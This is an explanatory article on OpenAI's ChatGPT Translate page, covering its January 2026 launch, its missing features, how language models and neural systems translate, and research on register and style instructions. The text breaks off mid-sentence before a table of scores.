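# ChatGPT Translate: OpenAI's Translation Page and How It Compares with Google Translate

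## What is ChatGPT Translate, and what did OpenAI release?

ChatGPT Translate is a free web page for translating text. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, opened it in mid-January 2026. A visitor types or pastes text into one box and reads the translation in a second box beside it, as in Google Translate. Below the boxes are four style presets, which are buttons that ask ChatGPT for a translation in a particular style, such as a more formal one for business. Pressing a preset takes the visitor from the page to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

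The page required no account at launch, though people who logged in got some additional features, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026). It also required no paid subscription, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* (2026) from Slator, a translation-industry news site. OpenAI advertised translation of speech, photos and files on the page, but journalists found most of these features missing.

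### Machine translation before the page

Machine translation is translation by a computer program, which takes a text (the source text) and produces a version of it in another language (the target language).

Google launched Google Translate in April 2006 as a statistical system. It chose and arranged words using patterns it found in millions of documents, including United Nations and European Parliament records. For most pairs of languages, it translated the text into English first and then into the target language, and each step could introduce errors. The translations often had poor grammar.

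In November 2016 Google began moving Google Translate to neural machine translation (NMT). An NMT system is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It learns mainly from pairs of translated sentences, and it learns only to translate. Google's system translated a whole sentence at a time, so it could take the other words into account when choosing each one.

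ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is also a neural network but has much broader training. It first learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, then learns to follow instructions. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LLM translates on request, just as it summarises a report or drafts a letter. The distinction between LLMs and dedicated translation systems has become somewhat less clear, since Google used its own LLM, PaLM 2, to help add 110 languages to Google Translate in 2024.

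ChatGPT could already translate before January 2026. heise online's *OpenAI now has its own translation service with ChatGPT Translate* noted that many people had used the chatbot for translation since its introduction at the end of November 2022. Neowin's *New ChatGPT Translate tool focuses on tone and context, challenges Google Translate* described the page as a more focused way to do something ChatGPT could always do.

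OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, describes a translation office in the Minnesota state government that was using ChatGPT well before OpenAI had a translation page. The office began work in mid-2024. State agencies send in documents through a simple portal, ChatGPT writes a first draft, and human linguists review and correct it. The office handles 400 to 600 requests a month, focusing on Spanish, Hmong and Somali.

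### A launch without an announcement

The first report appears to be Android Authority's *ChatGPT Translate is here to take on Google Translate* (2026), published at 10:59 p.m. US Eastern time on 14 January. It describes a working page with the two boxes, automatic language detection, the presets and the jump to ChatGPT. Wider coverage came on 15 January. Weatherbed (2026), in The Verge's *OpenAI's ChatGPT translator challenges Google Translate*, found the page visually similar to Google's, down to the dropdown menus for choosing languages.

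SiliconANGLE and Slator both give 15 January as the launch date, but Android Authority described the working page at 11 p.m. US Eastern time on 14 January. It was already the 15th in Europe, so the discrepancy may be due to time zones. These are the dates on which journalists noticed the page. OpenAI had made no announcement, so "mid-January" is about as precise as the launch date can safely be.

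OpenAI had not commented, and SiliconANGLE guessed that the page was a prototype. The page advertised more than 50 languages but seemed to handle only 25, although counts of the languages have never agreed. It also mentioned translating uploaded files, which visitors could not yet do. OpenAI had released a prototype before, in July 2024, when it opened a search engine called SearchGPT to collect feedback from users, then folded it into ChatGPT a few months later. The guess was reasonable, but the page might also have been unfinished because OpenAI had simply released a small product early.

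OpenAI announced the page in a post on the social network X on 29 January 2026, two weeks after it appeared, and gave the number of languages as 47, according to LatestLY's *ChatGPT Translate Interface Launched by OpenAI, Supports 47 Languages* (2026). The post looks much more like a late announcement than a second release, although LatestLY, an Indian news site, called this a major upgrade. Apart from the new number, the features in its report are a dedicated page and the same choice of styles, both of which Android Authority had found on 14 January.

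LatestLY also wrote that the tool outperformed Google Translate in nuance and fluency. Its example was a screenshot of the English phrase "47 languages and counting" translated into Brazilian Portuguese as "47 idiomas e contando", but one short phrase is not enough to support that comparison.

### One translation, step by step

The phrase in that screenshot does serve to show how the page works. Suppose a visitor wants to put it into Portuguese.

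The page opens in a browser and shows two boxes side by side, each with a language menu. The source menu has a "Detect language" setting, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a hidden translation tool* compared to Google's. The visitor can also choose the source language by hand, as heise online found. This is safer for very short inputs, because the same word can exist in several languages. "Gift", for example, means "poison" in German. The visitor chooses the target language, here Brazilian Portuguese, from the second menu.

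The translation appears in the second box while the visitor is still typing, according to Android Central's *Meet ChatGPT Translate*. An icon over the result copies it. Up to this point, using the page is the same as using Google Translate, and someone who only wanted the Portuguese phrase can stop here.

A visitor who wants a more formal version of the phrase, perhaps for a company brochure, can choose the business preset. It opens ChatGPT with a prompt that contains the original text and an instruction to refine it. This is a regular chat, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate*, so the visitor can edit the prompt, ask why ChatGPT chose a particular word, or request another version. Slator considered this the notable difference from Google Translate and DeepL, another established translation service. In its view, the page makes translation an interactive rewriting process,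 while the older services return a single result.

News reports differ on what text the page sends to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE wrote that the revised text is carried over, which suggests that the page restyles its own translation and then passes it on. Android Central wrote that ChatGPT gets the original text together with the instruction. The second account fits the wording of the buttons better. The business preset reads "Translate this and make it more business formal", and "translate this" makes sense only if "this" is the source text. If so, a preset leaves the translation in the second box unchanged and asks ChatGPT for a new one, which may differ from the first in more than style.

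### What OpenAI advertised and what worked

OpenAI placed a good deal of advertising text below the translation tool, inviting visitors to type, speak, or upload an image such as a photo of a sign. It advertised the tool to students for help with grammar and language learning, to travellers for translating signs and menus, and to professionals for translating reports and business documents while keeping the style of the original.

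Much of this was missing in January. On desktop, the page accepted only plain text, Android Authority and heise online reported. In a phone browser, users could also speak into the microphone. Although the page advertised image support, Android Authority, heise online, Tom's Guide and Android Central found no way to add an image. heise online also found no way to upload a document.

| Input | Advertised on the page | Desktop browser, January 2026 | Phone browser, January 2026 |
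|---|---|---|---|
| Typed or pasted text | Yes | Worked | Worked |
| Speech | Yes | No microphone input | Worked |
| Photos | Yes | No way to add one | No way to add one |
| Files | Yes | No upload | No upload |

Slator concluded that voice was unavailable, which contradicts the entry for phones. Slator most likely tried the page only on a desktop computer, where everyone else also found voice unavailable. Two sites found and used the microphone on phones, which is stronger evidence than Slator not seeing it.

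Some early coverage also repeated OpenAI's advertising. Thurrott stated without qualification that the tool could translate text, voice or images. Android Authority wrote in its opening summary that users can upload an image, and in the next line that the tool lacks image support. Readers of this early coverage should check whether a claim describes something the journalist did or something OpenAI had promised.

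Google Translate already had most of the features that OpenAI's page lacked. It could translate images, documents and whole websites, read handwriting and interpret a conversation between two people, and it supported nearly 250 languages. In December 2025, Google had also announced improvements that used Gemini, its own family of LLMs, to better handle idioms and slang, along with a trial version of live speech translation through headphones. OpenAI's page had no phone app. Slator also saw no features for companies, such as links to other software or controls for several users, and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed which model the page used.

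### The page after January 2026

There is little evidence about the page itself after OpenAI's post of 29 January 2026. Another website hosts an unofficial, undated copy headed *Translate with ChatGPT*, but whoever runs that site could have altered it or left an old version up. The copy offers translation "across 40+ languages", whereas the page advertised more than 50 at launch. The lower figure fits the 47 languages in OpenAI's post, so the copy may date from after the launch, but it doesn't show how long the page stayed open. It is aimed at the same audience of students, travellers and professionals.

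One sentence in the copy may explain the missing features. It says visitors can upload files, speak aloud or share a photo of a sign or menu "using ChatGPT", and lists PDF, Word and PowerPoint among the file types that ChatGPT supports. Read literally, this describes the chatbot rather than the two boxes on the page. If the January text was similar, OpenAI was advertising ChatGPT's abilities on a page that did not have them. Visitors would hardly have noticed the distinction, because the copy also says, under "How it works", that they can "type, paste, speak, or upload" the material.

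OpenAI's own pages from later in the year do not establish whether the tool still exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) do not mention it in the entries from 27 February to 5 May or from 14 August to 30 October. Those entries include changes as small as a new way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam. They also include closures, such as OpenAI's notice in September that it would retire custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users had set up for particular purposes. The notes would probably have mentioned an important update to the translation page, or a formal end to it, if either had happened in those months. But OpenAI opened the page without an announcement and could have closed it the same way.

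The chatbot's home page does not settle the question either. A copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT* from 16 September 2026, as a visitor without an account would have seen it, has menu entries for images, plugins and deep research (a function that compiles long reports from the web), but none for translation. This is weak evidence that the translation page was removed, since Thurrott remarked in January that OpenAI was not really promoting the tool in ChatGPT's main interface. The page may have gone by September, or it may still have been available to people who knew its address or found it through a search engine.

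People could also translate in ChatGPT itself, and by the autumn of 2026 the chatbot had much of what the translation page's two text boxes had lacked. Logged-in users could upload files. From the end of August, users who asked how to pronounce a word could tap it to hear it aloud. On 1 October, iPhone app users began to get a scanner that photographs several sheets of paper and joins them into one PDF for the chat, which would suit a traveller with a foreign contract better than a box for pasted text. ChatGPT Voice handled speech, and on 15 October OpenAI added new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

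## What runs behind the page, and how does a language model translate?

OpenAI did not say which model produces the translations. Most people who looked into it in January 2026 concluded that it was an ordinary ChatGPT model instructed to translate, but others suspected a purpose-built translation system because the page was fast. NMT systems and LLMs take different input and make different kinds of errors, so knowing how each works makes these guesses easier to judge.

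### How both kinds of system write a translation

NMT systems and LLMs both write a translation one token at a time. At each step, the system gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It picks one, adds it to the translation and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the text.

Call the input $x$ and the translation $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

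$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The probability of each new token depends on the input and on everything the program has written so far. Ideally the program would find the translation whose token probabilities have the highest product, but there are far too many possible translations to check. The simplest shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chatbots more often pick tokens at random while favouring the probable ones, which is one reason the same request can produce two different translations.

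The formula is the same for both designs. What differs is the content of $x$, and how the program learned the probabilities.

In an NMT system, $x$ is the source text, usually one sentence. A system that covers many languages also needs a tag for the target language. The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole sentence and turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "loan" than beside "river". The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it combines the tokens it has already written with the encoder's numbers, giving most weight to the parts of the source that matter for the next token.

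An NMT system learns from parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their human translations. For each pair, training adjusts the network so that the formula gives the human translation a higher probability. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) treats this training objective as the main difference between NMT systems and LLMs. Because of this objective, an ordinary NMT system has no way to take instructions, so if a user types "make this formal" above the text, the system will translate those words too.

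The LLMs behind chatbots usually have no separate encoder. One network reads a single text and continues it, so $x$ is everything before the translation, including the source text, the request to translate it, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the service gives the model before the user's text and normally doesn't show to the user.

*Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a translation prompt. The researchers, at the Chinese company Xiaomi and Xiamen University, trained open translation models (models that anyone can download). Their prompt first asks for a translation from one named language to another. It then gives the name of the source language and the sentence, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The most natural continuation is the translation.

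In its first round of training, an LLM learns the same kind of probabilities from text that isn't divided into source and translation. Given the tokens $w_1$ to $w_{n-1}$ of any document, it learns to predict $w_n$. Translation is the case where the document so far is a request to translate followed by a sentence in another language.

This makes an LLM flexible, because a user can include anything they can write down in $x$, such as the previous paragraph of a letter, a list of preferred terms or a description of the reader. But the source text and the instructions reach the model in one stream, so the model may treat the source text as an instruction and answer it instead of translating it.

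### A worked example: "bank"

In Spanish, the "bank" in "She walked to the bank" is "banco" if it means the financial kind and "orilla" if it means the side of a river. The table gives invented probabilities for the two translations, "Caminó hasta el banco" and "Caminó hasta la orilla", treating each word as one token. The first column of numbers is for the sentence on its own. The second is for the same sentence when the source text begins with "They had fished in the river all morning", which the model has already translated.

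| Next word | Sentence alone | After the river sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Caminó" (she walked) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "hasta" (to), after "Caminó" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "el" (the, masculine), after "Caminó hasta" | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| "banco", after "Caminó hasta el" | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "la" (the, feminine), after "Caminó hasta" | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| "orilla", after "Caminó hasta la" | 0.80 | 0.90 |

For the sentence alone, the formula gives the financial version ("banco") a probability of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.34, and the riverside version ("orilla") 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.12 × 0.80, or about 0.04. After the river sentence, the riverside version is more likely, at about 0.30 compared with 0.04 for the financial version. The remaining probability belongs to other wordings, such as "Fue al banco" ("She went to the bank").

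The model makes its choice when it writes the article, one word before the noun, because Spanish articles agree with the noun's gender. Once it has written "la", the masculine "banco" is very unlikely. The model does not go back and change words it has written, although some models can work through a draft before they start the answer.

An NMT system can also get this right if the sentence mentions both the river and the bank. But if only the previous sentence mentions the river, and the system translates one sentence at a time, the river is not part of $x$ and the first column applies. Developers can build NMT systems that read several sentences together, so this is a limit of the usual set-up rather than of neural translation itself.

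An LLM has no advantage here unless the visitor pastes in context along with the sentence. OpenAI's page translates as the visitor types, so someone who adds a line about the river could in principle see "banco" change to "orilla", if the page sends the model the whole text each time.

Google Translate no longer fits neatly on the NMT side, so this is not a comparison of Google with OpenAI. The Gemini improvements of December 2025 began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) gives the example of "stole my thunder", translated into Spanish as "me robó todo el protagonismo", roughly "stole all the limelight from me". Google chose this example, so it illustrates the aim better than the typical result. Some Google Translate users were therefore already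 getting translations from an LLM a month before OpenAI's page appeared.

### Where an LLM's ability to translate comes from

A program trained to predict text can also translate, which is a little surprising. The usual explanation is "incidental bilingualism," meaning that large collections of text contain some material in two languages, even if nobody put it there to teach translation. Examples would be a bilingual public notice or a forum post that explains a foreign phrase.

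In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this ability in the training data of PaLM, an earlier Google LLM. Other researchers had noticed bilingual text while checking samples of such data by hand. Briakou and colleagues built automatic tools to measure it at scale and examined how it related to the model's translations.

Bilingual text in a model's training data may not be the reason the model translates well. Testing this requires training models with and without such text. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports such an experiment. Some models had no parallel data, while others had the same parallel data at the beginning of training, at the end, or spread throughout.

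The models that got the parallel data first learned to translate, though they needed a few examples in the prompt to do it well. After the parallel data ran out and training continued on other text, they lost the ability completely. They differed from the models that got the data later only in when they got it, so the order of training must have caused the loss.

This complicates the explanation based on incidental bilingualism. The rest of the training data also contained some bilingual text, which *Just Go Parallel* examines separately, but it was evidently not enough to preserve the ability to translate. Commercial models may train on far more bilingual text because they train on far more text overall, or their makers may add translations on purpose. OpenAI does not publish the make-up of its training data, so both explanations remain possible for ChatGPT. A very large model might also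 lose less of the ability than the models in a research experiment.

An LLM needs a suitable prompt to translate reliably. After only its first stage of training, it continues a text in any plausible way. Asked to translate one sentence, it might add a second sentence to translate, as if it were writing a school exercise. One solution is to include example translations in the prompt. Shang and colleagues gave several open LLMs eight sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, and then a new sentence followed only by an equals sign.

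With this prompt, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 did better on average than NLLB, an NMT system with 54.5 billion parameters from the No Language Left Behind project. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Gemma 3 was ahead in all four groups of language pairs that Shang and colleagues tested (from English, into English, from Chinese and into Chinese). So a general model can beat a dedicated translation model several times its size, at least on automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations.

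The other solution is instruction training, in which the model is trained on many requests paired with good responses. It then treats "translate this into Spanish" as a task to carry out, even without examples. ChatGPT's models have had this training, which is why people could use the chatbot as a translator from its first day.

### What extra training on translation adds

Developers can also train a general LLM further on translation. If that makes a big difference, OpenAI would have had a good reason to build a special model for its page.

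Shang and colleagues did this in two stages with Gemma 3, an open model. In the first, the model continued its original kind of training on up to 3 billion tokens for each of 46 languages. They used translated sentence pairs where they had them and made up any shortfall with text in a single language. Their collection held about 4.9 billion pairs, each with English or Chinese on one side. In the second stage, the model learned to follow translation requests from about 264,000 selected pairs. LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the candidate translations for this set, and automatic metrics picked the best one for each sentence.

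The table shows the average score for translation out of English before and after both stages. The scores come from COMET, a neural network trained to judge translations, and higher is better. The untrained models had eight examples in the prompt.

| Size of Gemma 3 | COMET before | COMET after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 76.87 | 88.17 | 11.30 |
| 4 billion parameters | 86.21 | 89.70 | 3.49 |
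| 12 billion parameters | 88.66 | 90.16 | 1.50 |

The smallest model gained by far the most. If the pattern continues, a company with very large general models would gain little from a separate translation model. But extending a trend from three points is risky, and good systems all score close together near the top of the COMET scale, so a small gain there may reflect a real improvement.

Results from Google suggest that training a general model further for translation improves its translations. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 3 with TranslateGemma, a version trained further for translation, using MetricX, a metric that estimates errors, so lower is better. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the score fell by more than a quarter in both languages reported here, from 1.63 to 1.19 for English into German and from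 6.40 to 4.61 for English into Estonian. The 4-billion model's scores fell by similar proportions, 29% for German and 25% for Estonian, so on this measure the largest model benefited about as much as the smaller one. The 12-billion TranslateGemma also beat the general 27-billion model in both languages, which matters to a company that serves translations because a smaller model costs less to run.

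Shang and colleagues found that the second stage of training needed only about 100,000 pairs for their largest models, and that adding more helped little. Only 154 of those pairs linked Chinese with a language other than English, yet the models could translate between Chinese and dozens of other languages. They had presumably learned the languages earlier, including from the Chinese pairs in the first stage, and the second stage mostly taught them how to respond to a request.

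A translator can also be trained without reference translations. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from Shang and colleagues' models. The model generated eight translations of each source sentence. Two automatic metrics scored each translation by comparing it with the source, and the average of the two scores became its reward. If a language detector found the wrong language, the reward was zero, because a metric can give a high score to fluent text even when it is in the wrong language. Training then made translations that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

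Finally, Han and colleagues averaged the parameters of the new and old models in equal parts, to keep the new one from drifting too far. On one set of test sentences, the two metrics rose by 2.75 and 2.44 points, averaged over three model sizes. On another set, the overlap in wording with human translations fell by 1.21 points. Han and colleagues reasonably consider this fall less informative, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. But the two metrics that rose also supplied the rewards in training, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what scores well on them.

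It is unclear why OpenAI chose the model behind the page. A specialized model might have given it better translations or lower costs, while a general model needed no new training and already translated well. In tests by Shang and colleagues, GPT-5 came close to Google Translate on COMET without any special preparation.

### Which model did the page use?

The most useful clue to what runs behind the page came from its mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate* reported that the second box sometimes showed a chatbot's request for clarification, which the visitor had no way to answer. The Decoder inferred that the tool was essentially a prompt in a new interface rather than a specialised translation model.

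The first half of that inference is strong. An NMT system is trained only to turn a text into its translation, and when it fails it tends to drop words, repeat itself or mistranslate. Nothing in that training would lead it to ask the user what they meant. The second half is less secure, because TranslateGemma and the Xiaomi models are also specialised, but began as general LLMs. If OpenAI had adapted one of its own models for translation, some chatbot behaviour could have remained.

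Users also reported more direct evidence. According to a news aggregator, the developer Sash Zats reported in January that the page ran on plain GPT-5 with a visible system prompt. In a short discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied on the site frontpage, one user reported seeing the system prompt, and another concluded that the page was just a custom GPT with a more focused interface.

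The reports agree that there was a system prompt, as one would expect if The Decoder was right. But they are only claims by individual users, and an LLM can invent a plausible system prompt when it has none. Matching copies of the text from several people would be much better evidence.

I would not put as much weight on the name "GPT-5".

LLMs often get their own version wrong, so a model's output about its own version would not settle which model runs the page. The name "GPT-5" also covers several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The page could have used any of these. OpenAI had also already released a newer model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and people sometimes use "GPT-5" loosely for the whole series.

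TechSpot reported that ChatGPT Translate usually took less than five seconds to translate short passages, noticeably quicker than the same request in ChatGPT. That speed had led to speculation that it runs on a dedicated or heavily optimised system.

The difference could have simpler explanations. The page could send every request to a fast general model, with no router and no time spent on reasoning. It also needs to produce only the translation, while ChatGPT may add notes or alternatives, and every extra token takes time. Updating the translation as the visitor types would give OpenAI a good reason to choose a small, fast model, but it need not be a translation model. Someone would have to time the page against OpenAI's fast general models, run on their own with the same short prompt, to tell which kind it uses.

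The page most likely used a general ChatGPT model with a system prompt. This explains the chatbot replies and the users' reports, and a fast model would explain the speed. An LLM with extra translation training is possible, but a conventional NMT system is very unlikely. OpenAI's post of 29 January is consistent with this conclusion but adds little support, because LatestLY reports that the company presented a dedicated interface, which could run on either a general or a dedicated model.

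The two boxes and the style presets may have used different models. A preset opens an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, so the new translation comes from whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time. If the boxes ran on the original GPT-5 in January, a visitor who pressed a preset could have switched to GPT-5.2 without noticing. Some of the difference between the two translations would then have come from the change of model rather than the requested style.

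ChatGPT's models have changed several times since. OpenAI planned to retire the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4o and other older models (OpenAI, *Model release notes*, 2026). It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). In October, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6, with a model called Sol for paying users and one called Luna for the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

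None of this shows what happened to the translation page. OpenAI kept the retired models available through its API, which lets outside developers use them in their own software, so it may have left the page on an old model too. It could also have replaced the model without telling anyone. Tests from January 2026 therefore describe the page only as it was then. Translations made in ChatGPT itself after October come from a different generation of models.

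## What do the style controls change?

Each style preset opens ChatGPT with a ready-made instruction. The wording of the instructions below comes from Tom's Guide, and their short names and uses come from Neowin.

| Short name | Instruction | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Make it more fluent | "Translate this and make it sound more fluent" | Smoothing out robotic phrasing |
| Business formal | "Translate this and make it more business formal" | Professional vocabulary |
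| Explain like I'm 5 | "Translate this as if you're explaining it to a child" | Simplifying jargon |
| Academic | "Translate this for an academic audience" | Research and essays |

Neowin called the jump to ChatGPT "clunky" and would have preferred to see the changes on the translation page itself. That seems fair, since a visitor who wants to compare the plain and formal versions has to go back and forth between two pages. But the visitor can at least edit the instruction in ChatGPT, as heise online noted.

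Editing matters because none of the presets is for casual translation, which is a common need. A visitor writing to a friend has to type a request for a casual tone into ChatGPT.

### Why a translator has to be told the register

Register is how formal a piece of language is. English speakers adjust it too, but in many other languages it is part of the grammar, so a writer has to choose. In French, "you" is "tu" to a friend or a child and "vous" to a stranger or a customer, and the verb changes with it. "Can you help me?" could become "Tu peux m'aider ?" or "Vous pouvez m'aider ?", and the English doesn't show which is right. More of the source text may not help, because often only the writer knows how well the two people know each other.

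Japanese requires a choice between polite and plain verb forms even when a sentence addresses nobody. In DeepL's example, a sentence saying that its headquarters is in Cologne ends in "arimasu" in the polite form and "aru" in the plain form. The polite form suits a business email, while the plain form suits academic papers and news articles as well as chats with friends. So the business and academic presets should often produce different verb endings in Japanese, although an English speaker would call both styles formal.

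Korean has more levels. Grammars usually list seven, though several are now rare. The verb "do" is "hamnida" to a customer or in a work meeting, "haeyo" between colleagues in a more relaxed setting, "hae" between close friends, and "handa" in newspapers and books.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) measured how often the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 translated formally when it had no instruction about formality. The English sentences came from a test set in which people had marked the words that make a translation formal or informal. The table shows the results, counting only translations that contained one of those words.

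| Target language | Formal in chat about a topic | Formal in call-centre talk |
|---|---|---|
| French | 65.8% | 95.3% |
| Hindi | 68.2% | 95.0% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 69.9% |
| German | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 56.3% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 29.4% |
| Dutch | 0.0% | 29.4% |

The model evidently adjusted to the situation, because it was more formal in the call-centre setting in every language. But its Italian there was still informal about 70% of the time, and most Italian companies would expect their staff to use the formal "Lei" with a customer.

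OpenAI's models guess too. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) studied honorifics, the forms that show respect for a person the text mentions. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, translated into Hindi with the person's name in the text, it used honorifics in 56.1% of cases, compared with 86.6% in Hindi Wikipedia. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) describes the same weakness in translation systems generally. Without explicit control, they often produce Japanese that is too casual, or misuse its honorific forms.

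### "Hey, give me that report"

The technology site Digit used ChatGPT and Google Translate to translate "Hey, give me that report" into French. It asked only ChatGPT for a formal tone.

The sentence is a blunt order, and a close French version would be "Hé, donne-moi ce rapport", with the verb in its "tu" form. Changing only the verb gives "donnez-moi ce rapport", which is correct for a stranger or a manager but still abrupt. An employee trying to be polite would more likely drop the "hey", turn the order into a question and add "please", as in "Pourriez-vous me transmettre ce rapport, s'il vous plaît ?" ("Could you please pass me that report?").

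Someone who wants the polite sentence is therefore better off with a tool that accepts the request. But the test can't show that ChatGPT is better at choosing a tone without instructions. An informal French version is a good translation of an informal English sentence, and nothing in Google Translate's input indicated that Digit wanted anything else. To compare the defaults, Digit would have had to give both tools only the sentence.

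### How well models follow a style instruction

Merx and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether such requests work. They mainly tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and the newer Gemma 4, and did not test ChatGPT. The models translated 504 English passages into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without an instruction about audience, tone and purpose. Another LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for meaning and one for how well it fitted the purpose.

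In models with 12 billion parameters or more, the instruction raised the score for fit by an average of 10.2 points and the score for meaning by 2.6. In a second test, Gemma 3 27B did better with instructions in all but one of over 50 languages. Fit improved most, by 20 to 28 points, in languages such as Arabic and Japanese, which have plenty of training data and mark social distance heavily in their grammar. French, Italian and Dutch gained 13 to 16 points. Gujarati and Zulu gained little, so a preset may help speakers of small languages least.

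One of their examples is "I am glad that you agree", meant as a sarcastic message between two women who are friends. Without the instruction, Gemma wrote a stiff French sentence with "vous". With it, Gemma wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which sounds much more like a text message.

Instructions helped casual writing most. Conversation gained 16.5 points for fit and social media comments 14.8, but how-to articles gained only 2.5, and news in the larger test hardly changed. The lack of a casual preset therefore looks like a mistake. The business and academic presets could still change a translation noticeably. Merx and colleagues matched each instruction to the text's actual purpose, whereas a visitor might use the business preset to turn a chatty note into a formal letter, which is a bigger change than making a formal text sound formal.

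These scores come from an LLM judge, which is more trustworthy in some languages than in others. Merx and colleagues had one native speaker per language score 160 translations. On fit, the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer (1 would be perfect agreement). *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found that LLM judges systematically confused the Korean "haeyo" and "hapsyo" levels (the second is the level of "hamnida"). Adding a simple rule that checks the verb ending raised agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94.

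Merx and colleagues therefore also ran a test without an LLM judge, using the sentences with marked words. When told to write formally or informally, Gemma 3 27B used the right register 95.0% of the time on average across eight languages, compared with 50% for guessing. When the instruction described the situation without naming a register, the average was 93.1%. These figures exclude translations with no marked word, and only 39% of the Japanese translations had a marked word.

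The 93.1% also depends on a change to the test. One of the original descriptions was of two people who had just met on a public discussion forum, which the researchers expected to produce formal language. In German it did so only 7.4% of the time, so they replaced the forum with a professional conference. The informal German was arguably correct, because Germans usually say "du" to strangers on a forum. In Japanese, where strangers tend to be more polite, the forum description produced formal language 72.3% of the time.

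This suggests that someone using a preset could usefully edit it to describe the situation instead of naming a tone. "This is an email to a customer I have never met" lets ChatGPT apply the customs of the target language, while asking for "formal" imposes an English speaker's idea of what the situation needs. In the smaller languages, though, Merx and colleagues found that models needed explicit instructions such as "use casual language", and followed even those less reliably.

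Just pasting in more of the text was less effective. When Gemma 3 27B translated whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, the score for fit rose by only 0.3 points. When it wrote a short note on the paragraph's setting, reader and tone before translating, it got 71% of the benefit of an instruction that a person had checked. A visitor could ask ChatGPT to do the same.

Style instructions can also make a small model's translations worse. When asked only to translate a sentence into Javanese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma failed to write in Javanese 7.0% of the time. With a style instruction added, it failed 45.5% of the time, mostly by writing in another language, such as Indonesian. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions almost never failed this way. Training a model further on translation can weaken its ability to follow instructions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found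 that methods for preserving a model's general abilities during such training do not preserve its ability to follow translation-specific instructions, which in the study included requests for formality.

If OpenAI used a small or specialised model to make the two boxes fast, it had a technical reason to send style requests to ChatGPT. In that case, the jump to ChatGPT, though clunky, may have given visitors better results than restyling the text on the page.

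### When a new style changes the content

A translation is supposed to convey what the source text says, while an adaptation changes some of the content to suit a new reader, but there is no sharp line between them. Most people would accept "Pourriez-vous me transmettre ce rapport" as a translation of the order for the report, although it is no longer an order. Gemma's sarcastic message includes "finalement" ("in the end"), which is not in the English text but arguably helps convey the sarcasm.

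The child preset adapts the text the most. Suppose a lease says that a tenant who gives less than 60 days' notice forfeits the deposit. A version for a child might say that you have to tell the owner well before you move out, or you won't get your money back. This explains the rule well but omits the 60-day notice period, which the tenant needs to know.

*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar loss. Its model rewrote Russian texts in simpler Russian for learners at three levels, from B1 (intermediate) down to A1 (beginner), and a program scored how closely each version matched the original's meaning. Scientific texts scored 0.90 at B1, 0.83 at A2 and 0.70 at A1. Scores for other texts fell less, from 0.93 to 0.82. The simplified versions were also much shorter. The experiment didn't involve translation, whereas the child preset has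 to translate and simplify at once, so it has at least as many chances to lose something.

The "more fluent" option may seem the safest of the four, but it can hide a witness's hesitation or make a sentence clearer than a diplomat intended.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested instructions that pull in these two directions. They took sentences from novels, in 12 combinations of source and target language, and asked several LLMs for three versions. The first prompt simply asked for a translation. The "communicative" prompt asked for natural, culturally appropriate language, which is close to what the fluency preset requests. The "semantic" prompt told the model to keep to the meaning and avoid paraphrase. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the results from 1 to 7. These are the scores for GPT-4o:

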